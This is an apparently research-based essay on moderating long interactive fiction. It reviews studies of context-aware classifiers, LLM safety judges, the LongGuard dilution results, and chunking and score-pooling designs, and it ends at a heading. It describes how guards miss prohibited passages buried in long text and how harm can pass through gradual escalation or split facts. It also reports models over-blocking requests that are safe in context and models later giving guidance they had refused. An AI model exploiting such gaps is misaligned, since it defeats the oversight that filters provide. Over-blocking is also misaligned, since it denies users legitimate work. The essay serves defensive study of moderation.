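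Anuchitanukul and colleagues found a similar pattern on Reddit. They used F1, which combines recall and precision and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On the full test set of 5,307 posts, F1 was 0.511 for a classifier that saw only the post and 0.525 for the best one that also saw the earlier comments. On the 356 abusive posts that annotators had marked as needing context, the scores were 0.562 and 0.681. Since every post in that subset was abusive, these scores mean the classifiers caught about 39% and 52% of them. But only one of the five designs that used context gained this much. The other four scored between 0.550 and 0.576, and the simplest, which pasted all the text together, did worse than the post-only classifier on most of the datasets.

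Menini and colleagues found that their BERT classifier caught 87% of abusive tweets when neither it nor the human labellers saw any context, and 52% when both saw the previous tweet. Because the labels changed along with the input, the drop doesn't isolate the effect of context on the classifier. A classifier that treats swearing as abuse will agree with labellers who did much the same because they lacked context. The high scores of filters tested on isolated messages may partly reflect this agreement.

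If only some messages need context, a service could try to identify those and fetch the earlier text only for them. Xenos and colleagues trained a BERT model to predict a post's sensitivity to context from the post alone. Its average error was 9.2 percentage points, compared with 11.6 for always guessing the average. The improvement is modest, but the 250 posts the model picked from a pool of two million were clearly more sensitive than 250 random ones.

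### Do language models use the context?

The classifiers of 2020 and 2021 were small, but today's filters often build on much larger language models that can follow written instructions. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *CASE-Bench*, tested how well such models judge whether a request is safe to answer. They wrote two contexts for each of 450 requests that looked harmful, one meant to make the request safe to answer and the other unsafe. The contexts followed contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the right treatment of information depends on who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. About 21 people judged each of the 900 pairings of request and context, and context had a large effect on their answers.

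According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, seven models, most of them from 2024, agreed with the human majority between 78% (GPT-4o) and 89% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of the time. If people had given opposite labels to the two versions of every request, a judge that ignored context could have scored only 50%. The actual maximum for such a judge is higher, because some pairs got the same label twice. According to BriansIDP's *CASE-Bench* repository, requests in the category of child-related crimes count as unsafe in every context. Sun and colleagues found that models, especially commercial ones, disagreed notably with people in the safe contexts, which suggests that a model may block a request even when it has the facts that make the request acceptable.

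These numbers don't measure how often context matters in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the contexts to change the answer. They also put the decisive facts right next to the request.

In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on 194 English prompts that used slang or referred to events from after July 2024. Adding context that explained the unfamiliar term raised average F1 by 0.06, or about 10%. One model gained 0.09, while another did slightly worse. On 779 prompts and responses in four other languages, explaining local terms gave no consistent benefit, probably because most of the judges already knew them. The judges kept their original verdict on more than 70% of these samples. The explanations could make the right label easier to find but never changed it, so we can infer little from this experiment about stories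 in which earlier turns change the right label.

In another experiment, more directly relevant to fiction, they rewrote the safety policy, for example to make any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. On the multilingual prompts, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. When the researchers removed the word "safety" and asked for category 1 or 2 under the same rules, the judges changed more than twice as many. Most could also apply an absurd policy that banned only ball sports. The judges could follow unfamiliar rules, but when the rules concerned safety, they tended to follow their training instead. If a service adds "threats between characters are allowed" to its policy, the filter may still flag the warlord in passage A, even when given the whole siege story.

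### Is harm in the text or in the event?

All of these studies use context to find the right label for a text, but Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) argue in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* that the text has no such label. In their Contextual Stress Framework, toxicity belongs to an event made up of a message, a context and an audience. The same insult can hurt one reader, amuse a friend and mean nothing to someone who can't read the language.

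The framework gives each event two values between 0 and 1. The first, ν, is how strongly the audience perceives a violation of the relevant norms. The second, σ, is how much stress the message causes them. A function *g* combines the two into the toxicity of the event:

τ = *g*(ν, σ), where *g*(0, σ) = *g*(ν, 0) = 0

Toxicity never falls when either value rises, and it is zero if either value is zero. One option is to multiply the two values, so a stranger's death threat with ν = 0.9 and σ = 0.8 would have a toxicity of 0.72. A villain's threat in a horror story may cause nearly as much stress, but its toxicity is zero if the reader sees no violation. For a group, the framework takes a weighted average over its members, so whoever sets the weights decides how much one distressed reader counts against many indifferent ones.

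This explains well why a frightening story can be harmless. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu et al., 2026) makes a related point about advice on health and money, where the harm depends on who receives it. But Berezin and colleagues' account does not fully cover private fiction. A player who deliberately writes the scene in passage B may perceive no violation and feel no stress. If that player is the only audience, the toxicity is zero, even though the policy prohibits the scene. Technical instructions hidden in a story raise the same problem, because they do their harm later and to people who never read them. Berezin and colleagues do let the evaluator choose a wider audience, but the label then depends on how people outside the story would react to it, which is close to what an ordinary content policy is meant to capture.

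There is also the practical objection that moderators have to act on the text they have. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held workshops with 33 moderation professionals, who agreed that good moderation takes context into account. But a typical commercial moderator reviews hundreds of items a day and has seconds for each. Berezin and colleagues acknowledge that gathering more context can also mean collecting sensitive data about people's relationships and reactions.

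They propose treating missing context as uncertainty. A filter that lacks the decisive facts should abstain or pass the case to a person, and the service's operator should decide separately what to do with the filter's estimate. Abstaining also creates work for reviewers. If a filter sent 5% of turns to a person, the siege story would produce 15 cases. A service with 100,000 such stories a month would have 1.5 million cases, or 3,000 working days of review at 500 cases a day, a rate nobody could reach while reading the story behind each case.

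### From comments to fiction

The figure of about 5% should not be carried over to fiction, because stories contain far more text that looks prohibited, so context has many more chances to change the label. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) reports that 67.9% of 275,635 story prompts in a large release of WildChat carried the dataset's toxic label, compared with 33.7% of all the prompts the paper examined. (The 35% that Gupta and colleagues found for fiction counts whole conversations in an earlier release.) By contrast, workers judged only 1.5% of the Wikipedia comments toxic in context.

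Violence may play the same role in stories as swearing does on Twitter. For *Rushes* (2026), a dataset of interactive stories, researchers ran Microsoft's Azure filter on 3,982 generated texts. The filter gave 31.5% of them a violence score above zero, mostly at the lowest nonzero level. The researchers also reviewed all the content by hand and approved it. A service that blocked every score above zero would therefore have rejected almost a third of this approved material. This shows a gap between the filter and human readers, but not how much the gap would shrink if the filter saw the earlier story, since a higher threshold would also remove most of the flags.

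The lesson about averages does apply to fiction. A new filter could show no gain on random passages and still handle context-dependent ones much better, so its developers need to test those separately. Context-dependent passages can also be rare overall and still appear in most long stories. If the right label depended on earlier text in only 1% of turns, a 300-turn story would contain three such turns on average. If those turns fell at random, 95% of stories that long would have at least one.

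These studies tested context over much shorter distances than long interactive fiction can require. Xenos and colleagues showed raters one earlier post, with an average length of 69 words, and even Menini and colleagues used threads of tweets. The deciding fact for passage B is 198 turns back. A model that predicts context sensitivity from the passage alone probably wouldn't help there either. An angry "NO!!" is clearly a reply to something, and a death threat raises the question of who is speaking, but a romantic scene between two named characters gives no hint that a fact is missing. Recall can also fall as the window grows, and a single earlier comment is too short to show this.

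No public dataset appears to label the same passages of fiction both with and without the earlier story. The closest is the one in *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?* (2024), for which three people decided whether each of 4,135 five-sentence passages of fan fiction needed a particular warning, such as one for death. *Trigger Warnings* (2022) uses violence warnings for entire works, which don't show which passages prompted them or whether an earlier chapter changed the meaning of a later one.

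Building such a dataset would take a lot of work, but it would be feasible. At 250 words a minute, a person could read the siege story in four hours, labeling all 300 turns along the way. Three readers for each of 20 stories would need about 240 hours of reading, plus time to decide on labels, and would cover 6,000 turns. Other readers would label the same turns in random order, some seeing only the turn and some the latest four. A second group would read the full stories to measure how often labels change when the context stays the same. Getting readers to pay attention to the context would be harder than finding the time. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed crowd workers more of a discussion in early trials, the workers tended to ignore the context altogether, and the researchers had to add a question about the previous comment to make them read it.

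## Does a longer window make a classifier more accurate?

A longer window can give a filter the earlier story it needs to label passages A and B correctly. But the extra text can also make a prohibited passage harder to find, and most experiments with long windows have measured this second effect.

### One harmful sample in neutral text

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, took short samples that 17 existing safety benchmarks had labelled safe or unsafe, and surrounded each with neutral text from English Wikipedia to make inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. To keep the surrounding text harmless, they first discarded every piece that any of a group of guards flagged. The sample stood at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between, and the correct verdict for the whole input was the one the sample deserved alone.

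The test covered 13 guard models, two of them on both a strict and a loose setting, for a total of 15 configurations. The table gives recall on the unsafe samples for six of these and the average for all 15.

| Recall on unsafe samples (%) | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86 | 76 | 14 | 2 | 0.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 84 | 82 | 81 | 79 | 69 |
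| PolyGuard | 92 | 89 | 87 | 74 | 50 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 88 | 85 | 80 | 63 | 33 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56 | 25 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Nemotron Guard V2 | 64 | 47 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| Mean of all 15 | 73 | 61 | 44 | 31 | 23 |

Average recall fell by 50 points, but the guards differed widely. WildGuard was among the best at 256 words and caught almost nothing at 32,768, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b lost only 15 points. Chen and colleagues describe the decline as monotonic, which is true of the average but not of every guard. Nemotron Guard V2 recovered eight points after 4,096 words, and two other guards recovered slightly at the longest length.

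WildGuard collapsed partly because 40% of its outputs at 32,768 words did not follow the required format, and the scoring counted each of them as wrong. A service that blocked text whenever it could not read the verdict would over-block with this guard instead of missing harm. Average recall on safe samples hardly changed, rising by 1.3 points across all 15 configurations.

Average recall was already 12 points lower at 1,024 words, about five turns of the siege story, than at 256. The researchers did not test fiction as filler, but when they used real conversations from WildChat instead of encyclopedia text, the average recall of six guards also fell, from 69% to 27%.

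A sample's position also affected how easily the guards caught it. In text they judged as a user's prompt, samples at the start or end were easier to catch than samples in the middle, by 31 points at 16,384 words. In text they judged as a model's response, samples at the start were the easiest to catch, and samples at the end were no easier than those in the middle. If a service sends the whole siege to the filter as one long response, the newest turn is at the end.

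### Dilution or sheer length?

Adding neutral text changes two things at once. The input gets longer, and the harmful sample becomes a smaller share of it. Chen and colleagues define that share as

*s* = |*x*| / *L*

where |*x*| is the number of words in the sample and *L* is the number of words in the whole input. Recall on prompts was 74% when the sample made up at least half of the text and 32% when it made up less than half a percent. A prohibited turn of 200 words is 25% of a four-turn window, 5% of a window of 20 turns, and 0.33% of the whole siege story.

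To separate the two causes, the researchers filled the window with copies of the unsafe sample, so the input was just as long but all of it was harmful. Recall fell 18 points, from 85% to 68%, compared with 51 points in the matching comparison with neutral filler. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from dilution, the loss of recall when a prohibited passage is a small share of the text in the window.

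This control may understate how length affects the detection of a single passage, because a guard that misses one copy can still catch another. A second experiment, on six guards and the three longest lengths, avoids this problem. When the researchers hid everything except the harmful sample, recall rose from 48% to 70%. When they instead hid the sample and left an equal amount of filler visible, the guards still flagged 24% of the inputs, so some of the recall that remains in long windows is probably luck.

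### From attention to verdict

The guards in this analysis are language models that give their verdict after processing the last token of the input. At that point, components called attention heads determine how much each earlier token contributes. A head gives token *k* a score *e*ₖ and converts all the scores into weights that add up to 1:

*w*ₖ = exp(*e*ₖ/*θ*) / Σⱼ exp(*e*ⱼ/*θ*)

The temperature *θ* controls how strongly the head favours the highest scores. Because the weights have a fixed total, every new token takes some weight from the others. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) that if the scores stay within a fixed range, the weight on any single token eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of tokens.

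Suppose one token scores 5.7 higher than every other token. That gap is close to the average spread that Veličković and colleagues measured in two of Google's small Gemma models. At a temperature of 1, the higher-scoring token gets half of the weight in a text of 300 tokens, but only 0.33% in the 90,000 tokens of the siege story.

In real guards, attention on the harmful text falls more slowly than this. In LongGuard, the total attention on the harmful sample fell by a factor of between three and five as the text grew 128-fold. That was still enough to affect the next step, in which the guard subtracts its score for "safe" from its score for "unsafe" and answers "unsafe" if the difference is positive. As the neutral text grew, this difference shrank in all six guards analysed, and in several it often fell below zero, which turned a correct verdict into a miss.

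Attention, score difference and recall were also correlated after the researchers controlled for length. To test for a causal effect, they multiplied attention to the sample by eight in the 5% of heads that most reliably singled out the harmful text. This raised recall by 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The selected heads therefore contribute to the verdict, but the gain is much smaller than the 22 points from hiding the filler, so weak attention in a few heads is only part of the explanation.

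### A small amount of context can do much of the damage

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) found that added text changed guards' verdicts in both directions, rather than causing the steady losses one would expect from dilution. Five guards judged 6,795 harmful queries, first alone and then with harmless Wikipedia passages of the kind a search system might attach. With five passages attached, the guards changed their verdict on 11% of the queries, and 72% of those changes turned a right answer into a wrong one. When the guards judged responses to the queries, 8% of the verdicts changed.

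A single passage caused most of these changes, and using ten added few more for most guards. With a 20-word query and passages of about 170 words each, the query makes up 11% of the text when there is one passage and 1% when there are ten. If this share alone determined the result, the later passages should have had a larger effect.

She and colleagues suggest that the guards associate informative, harmless text with safe content. They also tested the kind of safe queries that filters often block by mistake. Adding the passages changed 14% of those verdicts, and two-thirds of the changes were corrections. The same shift towards "safe" reduced false alarms on innocent queries but increased misses on harmful ones. Telling the guards to ignore the passages only modestly reduced the number of changed verdicts, and for four of the five guards, it increased the share of changes on harmful queries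 that were errors.

This could make a longer window look better than it is. If a filter stops flagging passage A after receiving fifty turns of the siege, it may have identified the warlord as a villain, or fifty turns of harmless text may have made it less likely to flag anything. Testing only on legitimate fiction would not show which had happened. In the second case, the filter would also be less likely to flag passage C.

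Part of the problem is also that filters are not prepared for long text. Ronchetti (2026) studied a guard that compares a language model's internal activations on a new text with its activations on 50 allowed and 50 prohibited examples (*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*). On texts of more than 1,000 tokens, the guard ranked a random harmful text above a random harmless one 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Replacing the short examples with long ones raised this to 72%, with no change to the window. Training a filter on long stories might likewise recover some of the loss, although kNNGuard works differently from the guards in LongGuard.

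### Cutting the text into pieces

If the harmful share of an input is too small, the simplest remedy is to split the input into chunks. Chen and colleagues cut each input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, classified each piece separately and flagged the whole input if the classifier flagged any piece, a method known as chunking with an OR rule. In the siege story, a prohibited turn makes up 0.33% of the full text but 40% of a 500-word chunk.

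The full system first runs the guard on the whole text. If the verdict is "safe", the system uses a table to decide whether to split the text and how large the chunks should be, based on the text's length and whether it is a prompt or a response. Across six guards and five test sets, this raised the average result by 22 points. At 32,768 words on the main test, the F1 score rose from 40 to 79 out of 100.

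Gains varied widely around the average of 22 points. Two Nemotron guards gained 40 points each, and PolyGuard, already fairly robust, gained nothing. The average also combines F1 scores from three test sets with recall on attacks alone from the other two. Those two sets contain no safe samples, so a rule that flags more text cannot lose points on them.

The second remedy keeps the text whole and sharpens attention by lowering the temperature in the 1%, 5% or 10% of heads that best distinguish harmful text from filler. In the earlier example, halving the temperature would raise the token's weight in the siege story from 0.33% to about 50%. But a lower temperature favours whichever token scores highest, so it helps only if that token is the harmful one.

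Sharpening raised the average result by 13 points, but no single temperature suits every length. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) tested this in a simplified attention task with cards and found that a temperature tuned for 8 cards failed from 48 cards upward. A temperature that fell with the logarithm of the number of competing pairs worked at every size tested, up to 364. At LongGuard's longest length, the best fixed sharpening reached an F1 of 56, while the best fixed chunk size reached 78.

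Sharpening requires less computation, however. On the longest texts, it processed 1.8 times as many tokens as one ordinary reading, compared with 2.9 times for the chunking system. But it needs access to the guard's internals, which rules it out for most commercial filters. Chunking works with any filter, and is sometimes necessary because a filter limits text length. Sightengine's *What is the maximum text length?* gives a limit of 10,000 characters for the company's text classifiers, so the siege story would need at least 36 requests.

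### Many chances for a false alarm

Under the OR rule, each additional chunk gives a safe story another chance to be flagged. On LongGuard's main test, the chunking system raised the false alarm rate from 17% to 29%, while sharpening raised it to 22%. With 512-word chunks, the rate grew from 14% for texts of one chunk to 35% for texts of 64 chunks. When the longest texts were split into 64-word chunks, each had 512 chunks, and the guards flagged 75% of the safe texts.

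Those figures include mistakes on the safe samples themselves, many of which came from benchmarks of text designed to look dangerous. If the first chunk accounts for the initial 14% and the other 63 err independently, each extra chunk has a false alarm rate of about 0.44%. This rough estimate comes from an average over six guards and is probably too low for fiction, because the filler was encyclopedia text that other guards had already screened.

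For a clean story with *N* chunks and an independent false alarm rate *f* on each, the chance of at least one flag is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ

The siege story has 120 chunks of 500 words. Assuming the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of chunks, the OR rule would flag the story 45% of the time even if it contained nothing prohibited. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of chunks, the OR rule would flag the story 11% of the time, and at 2% it would do so 91% of the time. To keep false alarms on whole stories down to 2%, the filter could wrongly flag only about one chunk in 6,000.

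Suppose that 100 stories in a batch of 10,000 each contain a prohibited passage and that the filter catches 90% of such passages. At a false alarm rate of 0.5% per chunk, the rule would flag about 94 of the 100 bad stories, because a false alarm elsewhere in a story sometimes flags it even when the filter misses the prohibited passage. The rule would also flag about 4,475 clean stories, so only 2% of the flagged stories would contain anything prohibited.

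A filter's errors within a real story are correlated. If it mistakes one battle for real violence, it will probably make the same mistake in the next. At the same average error rate, it would therefore flag fewer stories than a filter with independent errors, but it would almost always flag the siege story.

A service that checks each turn as it is written has in effect already chunked the story. If it stores those verdicts, chunking the old turns again mostly repeats work. Chunking is more useful when a long text arrives all at once, such as a pasted chapter or a published adventure, or when the policy has changed since the turns were written. If the service then locks the whole story at the first flag, a single flagged chunk out of 120 ends the game.

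Some providers already reject an entire request over one passage. Z.ai and Moonshot did this with the bundles of encyclopedia text in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*. Three of the 1,024 paragraphs turned out to be the cause. They described a class of Taiwanese frigates, a purged Chinese intellectual, and a Hong Kong activist. Moonshot's filter reacted to all three, and Z.ai's reacted to at least the one about the activist.

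At a rate of three triggers in 1,024 paragraphs (0.29%), a random bundle of 256 paragraphs would have a 53% chance of containing at least one trigger, and a bundle as long as the siege story would have an 88% chance. The siege story itself is unlikely to mention the Taiwanese navy, but the same calculation applies to any rare trigger.

These filters caught one paragraph among a thousand, which most of LongGuard's guards probably would have missed. They may scan for particular phrases or process the text in pieces. Z.ai accepted the paragraph about the activist after the researcher deleted one sentence from it. That sentence mentioned both his detention and an accusation of soliciting prostitutes, so the test can't show whether the political or the sexual content caused the rejection.

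Long inputs can also fail for reasons unrelated to their content. In the OpenAI forum thread *Moderation raises 429 rate limit error for long input*, a developer reported that the company's moderation service returned errors on long texts. Korean accounted for 66% of the errors but 0.5% of the data. The developer worked around the errors by splitting the text into chunks.

### Overlapping chunks and pooled scores

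Cutting a story at fixed intervals can split a prohibited passage so that neither half looks complete. Overlapping chunks reduce this risk. If each 500-word chunk repeats the last 125 words of the one before, any passage of up to 125 words will appear whole in at least one chunk. The siege story then needs 160 chunks instead of 120. With a 0.5% chance of a false flag on each chunk, the chance of at least one in the story would rise from 45% to as much as 55%, though probably less, because neighbouring chunks share text and the classifier tends to make the same errors on them.

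Overlap is common enough that ready-made software supports it. RageAgainstThePixel, which publishes a software library for OpenAI's services, documents a function that splits text into overlapping chunks and stops at the first flagged one. Stopping early saves requests on flagged text, but a story with no flagged chunks still has to be checked in full. It also leaves no record of whether the flagged chunk was the only one or one of fifty.

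A service that scores every chunk can combine the scores in other ways. One is a "soft OR", which *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025) uses to select scientific papers. If chunk *c* has score *μ*꜀, the score for the document is

*p* = 1 − Π꜀ (1 − *μ*꜀)

The product can cover all the chunks or only the highest-scoring few. The next table applies several rules to three invented stories of 120 chunks each. In the first, every chunk scores 0.01. In the second, one chunk scores 0.95, as passage C might, and the rest score 0.01. In the third, ten chunks score 0.40 and the rest score 0.01.

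| Rule | Clean story | One strong chunk | Ten doubtful chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Mean of the top two | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Mean of all chunks | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Soft OR, all chunks | 0.70 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Soft OR, top five | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Averaging the scores of all chunks dilutes the high ones again. Taking the soft OR of all chunks has the opposite problem, because 120 negligible scores combine into a high one. Limiting the soft OR to the five highest scores works much better in this example, but it also flags the third story, which might be a crime novel with ten tense scenes. We can't determine with any formula whether that story breaks the policy.

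Ronchetti compared two of these rules on long prompts, with a reading every 256 tokens. The mean of the top two readings ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones 82.8% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the highest reading alone, a difference smaller than the margin of error. Most of the improvement came from taking several readings, since a single reading at the end achieved only 72.2%. The harmful prompts in this collection were harmful throughout, and their first, middle and last pieces were about equally revealing. The top-two rule suits such text better than a story with one prohibited passage, where it would halve the strongest score.

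Another option is to wait for repeated flags. *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021) describes a detector for grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust in order to abuse them. After each new message, the detector classifies a window of the latest 50 messages, and it raises an alarm only if enough of the last ten windows look suspicious. Requiring more suspicious windows raised precision but lowered recall and delayed alarms. When five were required, the best of the paper's three systems had a recall of 96% and a precision of 82%.

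They could not test how the system handles a long innocent chat. The grooming chats in their data averaged about 2,000 messages, but the innocent material came in short segments averaging 36. It is therefore unknown how many false alarms the system would raise over months of ordinary conversation, which matters most for a long story. Their labels also applied to whole chats. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025) argues that such labels do not show which messages are dangerous, and labels individual turns instead.

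With a false-positive rate of 0.5% per chunk, requiring two flagged chunks instead of one would cut the chance of a false alarm on the siege story from 45% to 12%. But if passage C fits within a single chunk, the rule would catch it only about 42% of the time, and nearly always because a harmless chunk was also flagged. Requiring two flags makes sense when the harm is a pattern across several chunks, but it is a poor rule for a single paragraph of dangerous instructions.

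### Finding a passage and interpreting it

LongGuard gives a sample the same label whatever text surrounds it, so it counts every changed verdict on an unsafe sample as an error. That would be right for passage C. But a guard that correctly stopped flagging passage A because earlier text showed that the speaker was a villain would also lose points. LongGuard therefore measures how well a guard finds harmful text in a long window, and gives no direct evidence about whether the guard can use the earlier story to interpret a passage.

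Chunking helps a filter find the engineer's instructions in passage C because they make up a large share of some chunk, wherever they appear in the siege. In passage A, chunking removes the context that would excuse the threat, and the OR rule then applies the filter's mistake to the entire story. In passage B, it separates the character's age from the romantic scene. The chunk containing turn 12 mentions a fifteen-year-old but nothing sexual, while the chunk containing turn 210 has a romantic scene but no ages. A filter that judged each chunk correctly would allow both, and no rule for combining those two verdicts could detect the violation.

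Ronchetti has some direct evidence of this difference. The study also tested whether the guard could tell if an answer was supported by an earlier passage. Taking readings along the way had helped with harmful prompts, but here it lowered the result from 60.7% to 56.2%, close to guessing. The early readings came before the answer, so they could not show whether the answer contradicted the passage. The margins of error overlap, so the drop might be chance, but the readings did not help.

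One workaround is to pair each new turn with every earlier chunk, so that the scene at turn 210 appears beside the age given at turn 12. Ronchetti tried a version of this by attaching the question and answer to every piece of the passage. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the underlying text-comparison model had done no better on short passages. For the siege story, pairing would take about 18,000 checks over 300 turns and cost $3.41 at Llama Guard 4's price of $0.18 per million tokens, somewhat more than rereading the whole story at every turn. A false alarm rate of 0.5% per check would also produce about 90 false flags.

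A more practical design would use a short window to find suspicious passages and a long one to interpret them. At a false alarm rate of 2%, the short filter would wrongly flag about six of the 300 turns. Rereading the story so far for those six would take about 270,000 tokens and cost five cents. The second reading could clear passage A, but it would never reach passage B because nothing in the short window would trigger a flag. Catching B would require running the long reading on every romantic scene or giving the filter the age from another source, such as a summary.

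The order of the two readings also matters. LongGuard's chunking system reads the whole text first, and the chunks can only add flags, so they can catch a passage the first reading missed but can't clear a threat it flagged. If the long reading could overrule the short one, dilution would cause the system to miss many prohibited passages. With 90% recall on the short window and LongGuard's average of 23% on the longest texts, the pair would catch only about 21% of prohibited passages if their errors were independent. Pointing the second reading to the exact passage should help, since the filter would no longer have to find it, but LongGuard did not test this. A safer rule would let the long reading clear only categories in which context can change the label, such as threats between characters, and not technical instructions that the policy prohibits in any setting.

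It would be fairly easy to test whether a long window helps a filter interpret a scene correctly or just makes it more lenient. Researchers could use two versions of the siege story that differ by one word in turn 12, which gives the character's age as thirty in one and fifteen in the other. Both stories would be the same length, and the romantic scene would take up the same share of each, but the filter should allow turn 210 only if the character is thirty. Repeating the test with other decisive facts, at distances of 5, 50 and 200 turns, would show how far back a filter can use the text in its window.

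## How can harm pass through a story when each passage looks acceptable?

A service that rereads the story only after a short-passage filter finds something suspicious will miss any harm that doesn't look suspicious in a single passage. At least four kinds of harm can occur in interactive fiction, and a filter needs different information to recognise each of them.

### Four kinds of harm

A prohibited depiction can depend on an earlier fact, as the romantic scene in passage B depends on the age given at turn 12.

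Characters can also give real-world instructions in dialogue, as the engineer does in passage C. The filter can judge these instructions without seeing the rest of the story, but doing so takes enough technical knowledge to tell a method that works from one that only sounds convincing.

In gradual escalation, a story moves in small steps from allowed content towards prohibited content. If the last step breaks the policy by itself, a filter that sees only the latest turns can catch it, and seeing the earlier turns would only have given more warning. The filter needs the earlier turns when no single turn breaks the policy but together they do, for example when a character explains a dangerous process piece by piece over many scenes.

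The fourth harm is to the player. Suppose that in passage D, the commander of the besieged city despairs, and a loyal friend tells him that death would bring him peace. A policy may well allow such a line in a tragedy. But if the player has said out of character that they feel the same despair, the line encourages a real person to harm themselves. Players may also speak about themselves through a character without ever breaking character.

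| Harm | Can the latest turns reveal it? | What else the filter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Depiction that depends on an earlier fact (B) | No | The fact |
| Real-world instructions (C) | Usually | Technical knowledge |
| Gradual escalation | Only if the last step breaks the policy | The earlier steps |
| Harm to the player (D) | Sometimes | What the player has disclosed |

*MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a test for models that discuss images, also separates risk that builds up over several turns from risk created by one early statement. In dialogues of the second type, several models refused an openly unsafe request but later gave detailed guidance when the questions looked legitimate on their own. The right label for those questions depended on the early request, much as it depends on the age in passage B. A filter given only the latest turns would miss both the request and the refusal.

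### What is left without the story?

One test for a passage is to remove the story and ask whether the rest would be useful to someone planning harm, or harmful to the person reading it. Without the engineer, the apprentice and the city, passage C still contains a working technique, however good the fiction around it is. Passage A contains only a threat against a fictional envoy.

The test protects a great deal of fiction, because most dark fiction, such as a chapter about a massacre, doesn't enable readers to do anything they couldn't do before. In the audit by Mahomed and colleagues, OpenAI's filter flagged many of the television scripts, mainly for violence, but few such scenes would help a violent person. The test would also clear Eisner's shipping puzzle, since nobody can misuse an invented harbour manifest. But usefulness is a matter of degree. A detective who names a poison tells the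 reader less than an encyclopedia does, so the service has to decide how much practical detail is too much.

Passage B also contains no useful information, even with the character's age included, but the policy prohibits the depiction itself. Without the rest of the story, the characters have no ages and the scene looks like a romance between adults. OpenAI's rules for its models draw a similar line, according to thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. They prohibit sexual content involving minors even when the model is only transforming text that the user supplied. Hazardous information is restricted instead, and the model may transform it if the user supplied it.

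The test is unreliable for passage D. "Death would bring you peace" looks harmful when addressed to an unknown reader, so the test would flag similar lines in many ordinary tragedies. It would pass a gentler line, such as a promise to support whatever the commander decides, although that line could do more damage to a player who had just disclosed a plan to die. For gradual escalation, the filter would have to apply the test to the accumulated text, since each piece might be useless on its own.

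### Do later turns carry more risk?

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent experiment on harm in longer role-play. It concerns AI companions, chatbots that play a friend, confidant or partner. The researchers built 1,300 settings, 100 for each of 13 categories of harm, including self-harm, hate speech, manipulation and infidelity. Each setting combined an invented user, a companion suited to that user and a two-sentence scenario designed to test one harmful behaviour. The categories came from *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), which analysed 35,390 conversation excerpts.

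Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, and ten language models that were not told what the test was about played the companion. For every setting and model, the researchers generated separate dialogues of one, three, five and seven turns. A turn is a user's message and the reply to it, so the longest dialogues contain 14 messages. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the companion had shown the harmful behaviour at any point.

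On average, 9.8% of the one-turn dialogues were unsafe, compared with 28.1% of the seven-turn dialogues. The rate rose with each increase in length for eight of the ten models. But a longer dialogue also gives the companion more chances to fail, so the table compares the results with two simple baselines that assume later turns are no riskier than the first.

| Turns | Observed unsafe share | Every setting has a 9.8% risk per turn | 30% of settings have a 33% risk per turn, the rest none |
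|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 19.7% | 26.6% | 21.0% |
| 5 | 25.1% | 40.3% | 25.9% |
| 7 | 28.1% | 51.4% | 28.2% |

If every turn carried an independent 9.8% risk, about 51% of the seven-turn dialogues would fail, far more than the 28% observed. Calculating this separately for each companion model and then averaging lowers the prediction to about 44%, which is still too high. Assuming instead that some settings are fragile and the others are safe fits much better. Under that assumption, the unsafe share rises quickly and then levels off, even though the risk per turn in each setting never changes. The rise alone therefore does not show that later turns are riskier.

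Liao and colleagues also report that 83.6% of the unsafe seven-turn dialogues first failed after turn one. If first failures were spread evenly over the dialogue, the figure would be 85.7%, because six of the seven turns come after turn one. Under the second model in the table, it would be only about 65%, so some risk may really build up over the dialogue.

The timing data don't fit the results from the one-turn dialogues, though. If 16.4% of the unsafe seven-turn dialogues failed at turn one, then about 4.6% of all seven-turn dialogues did, compared with 9.8% of the one-turn dialogues. These rates should be similar, because the companion's first reply couldn't depend on how long the dialogue would last. The judge may have cited a blatant reply from later in a long dialogue and left out a borderline one at the start, which would make failures look later than they were. If the timing data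 are accurate, the risk of a first failure was about 6% per turn in turns two and three, and about 3% in turns six and seven. Early failures in the fragile settings would explain that decline.

A better experiment would change only the turns before the user's message. The companion would answer the same message once after the real earlier turns and once after neutral turns of the same length. Any difference in the failure rate would then come from the history.

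*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) provides some evidence that later turns are riskier. The share of safe responses was high on the first turn and fell as low as 15% in longer conversations. Because this share counts individual responses, extra chances to fail can't explain the decline as they could if it counted whole conversations. The experiment covered only three models and two harmful goals.

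### Simulated pressure and short dialogues

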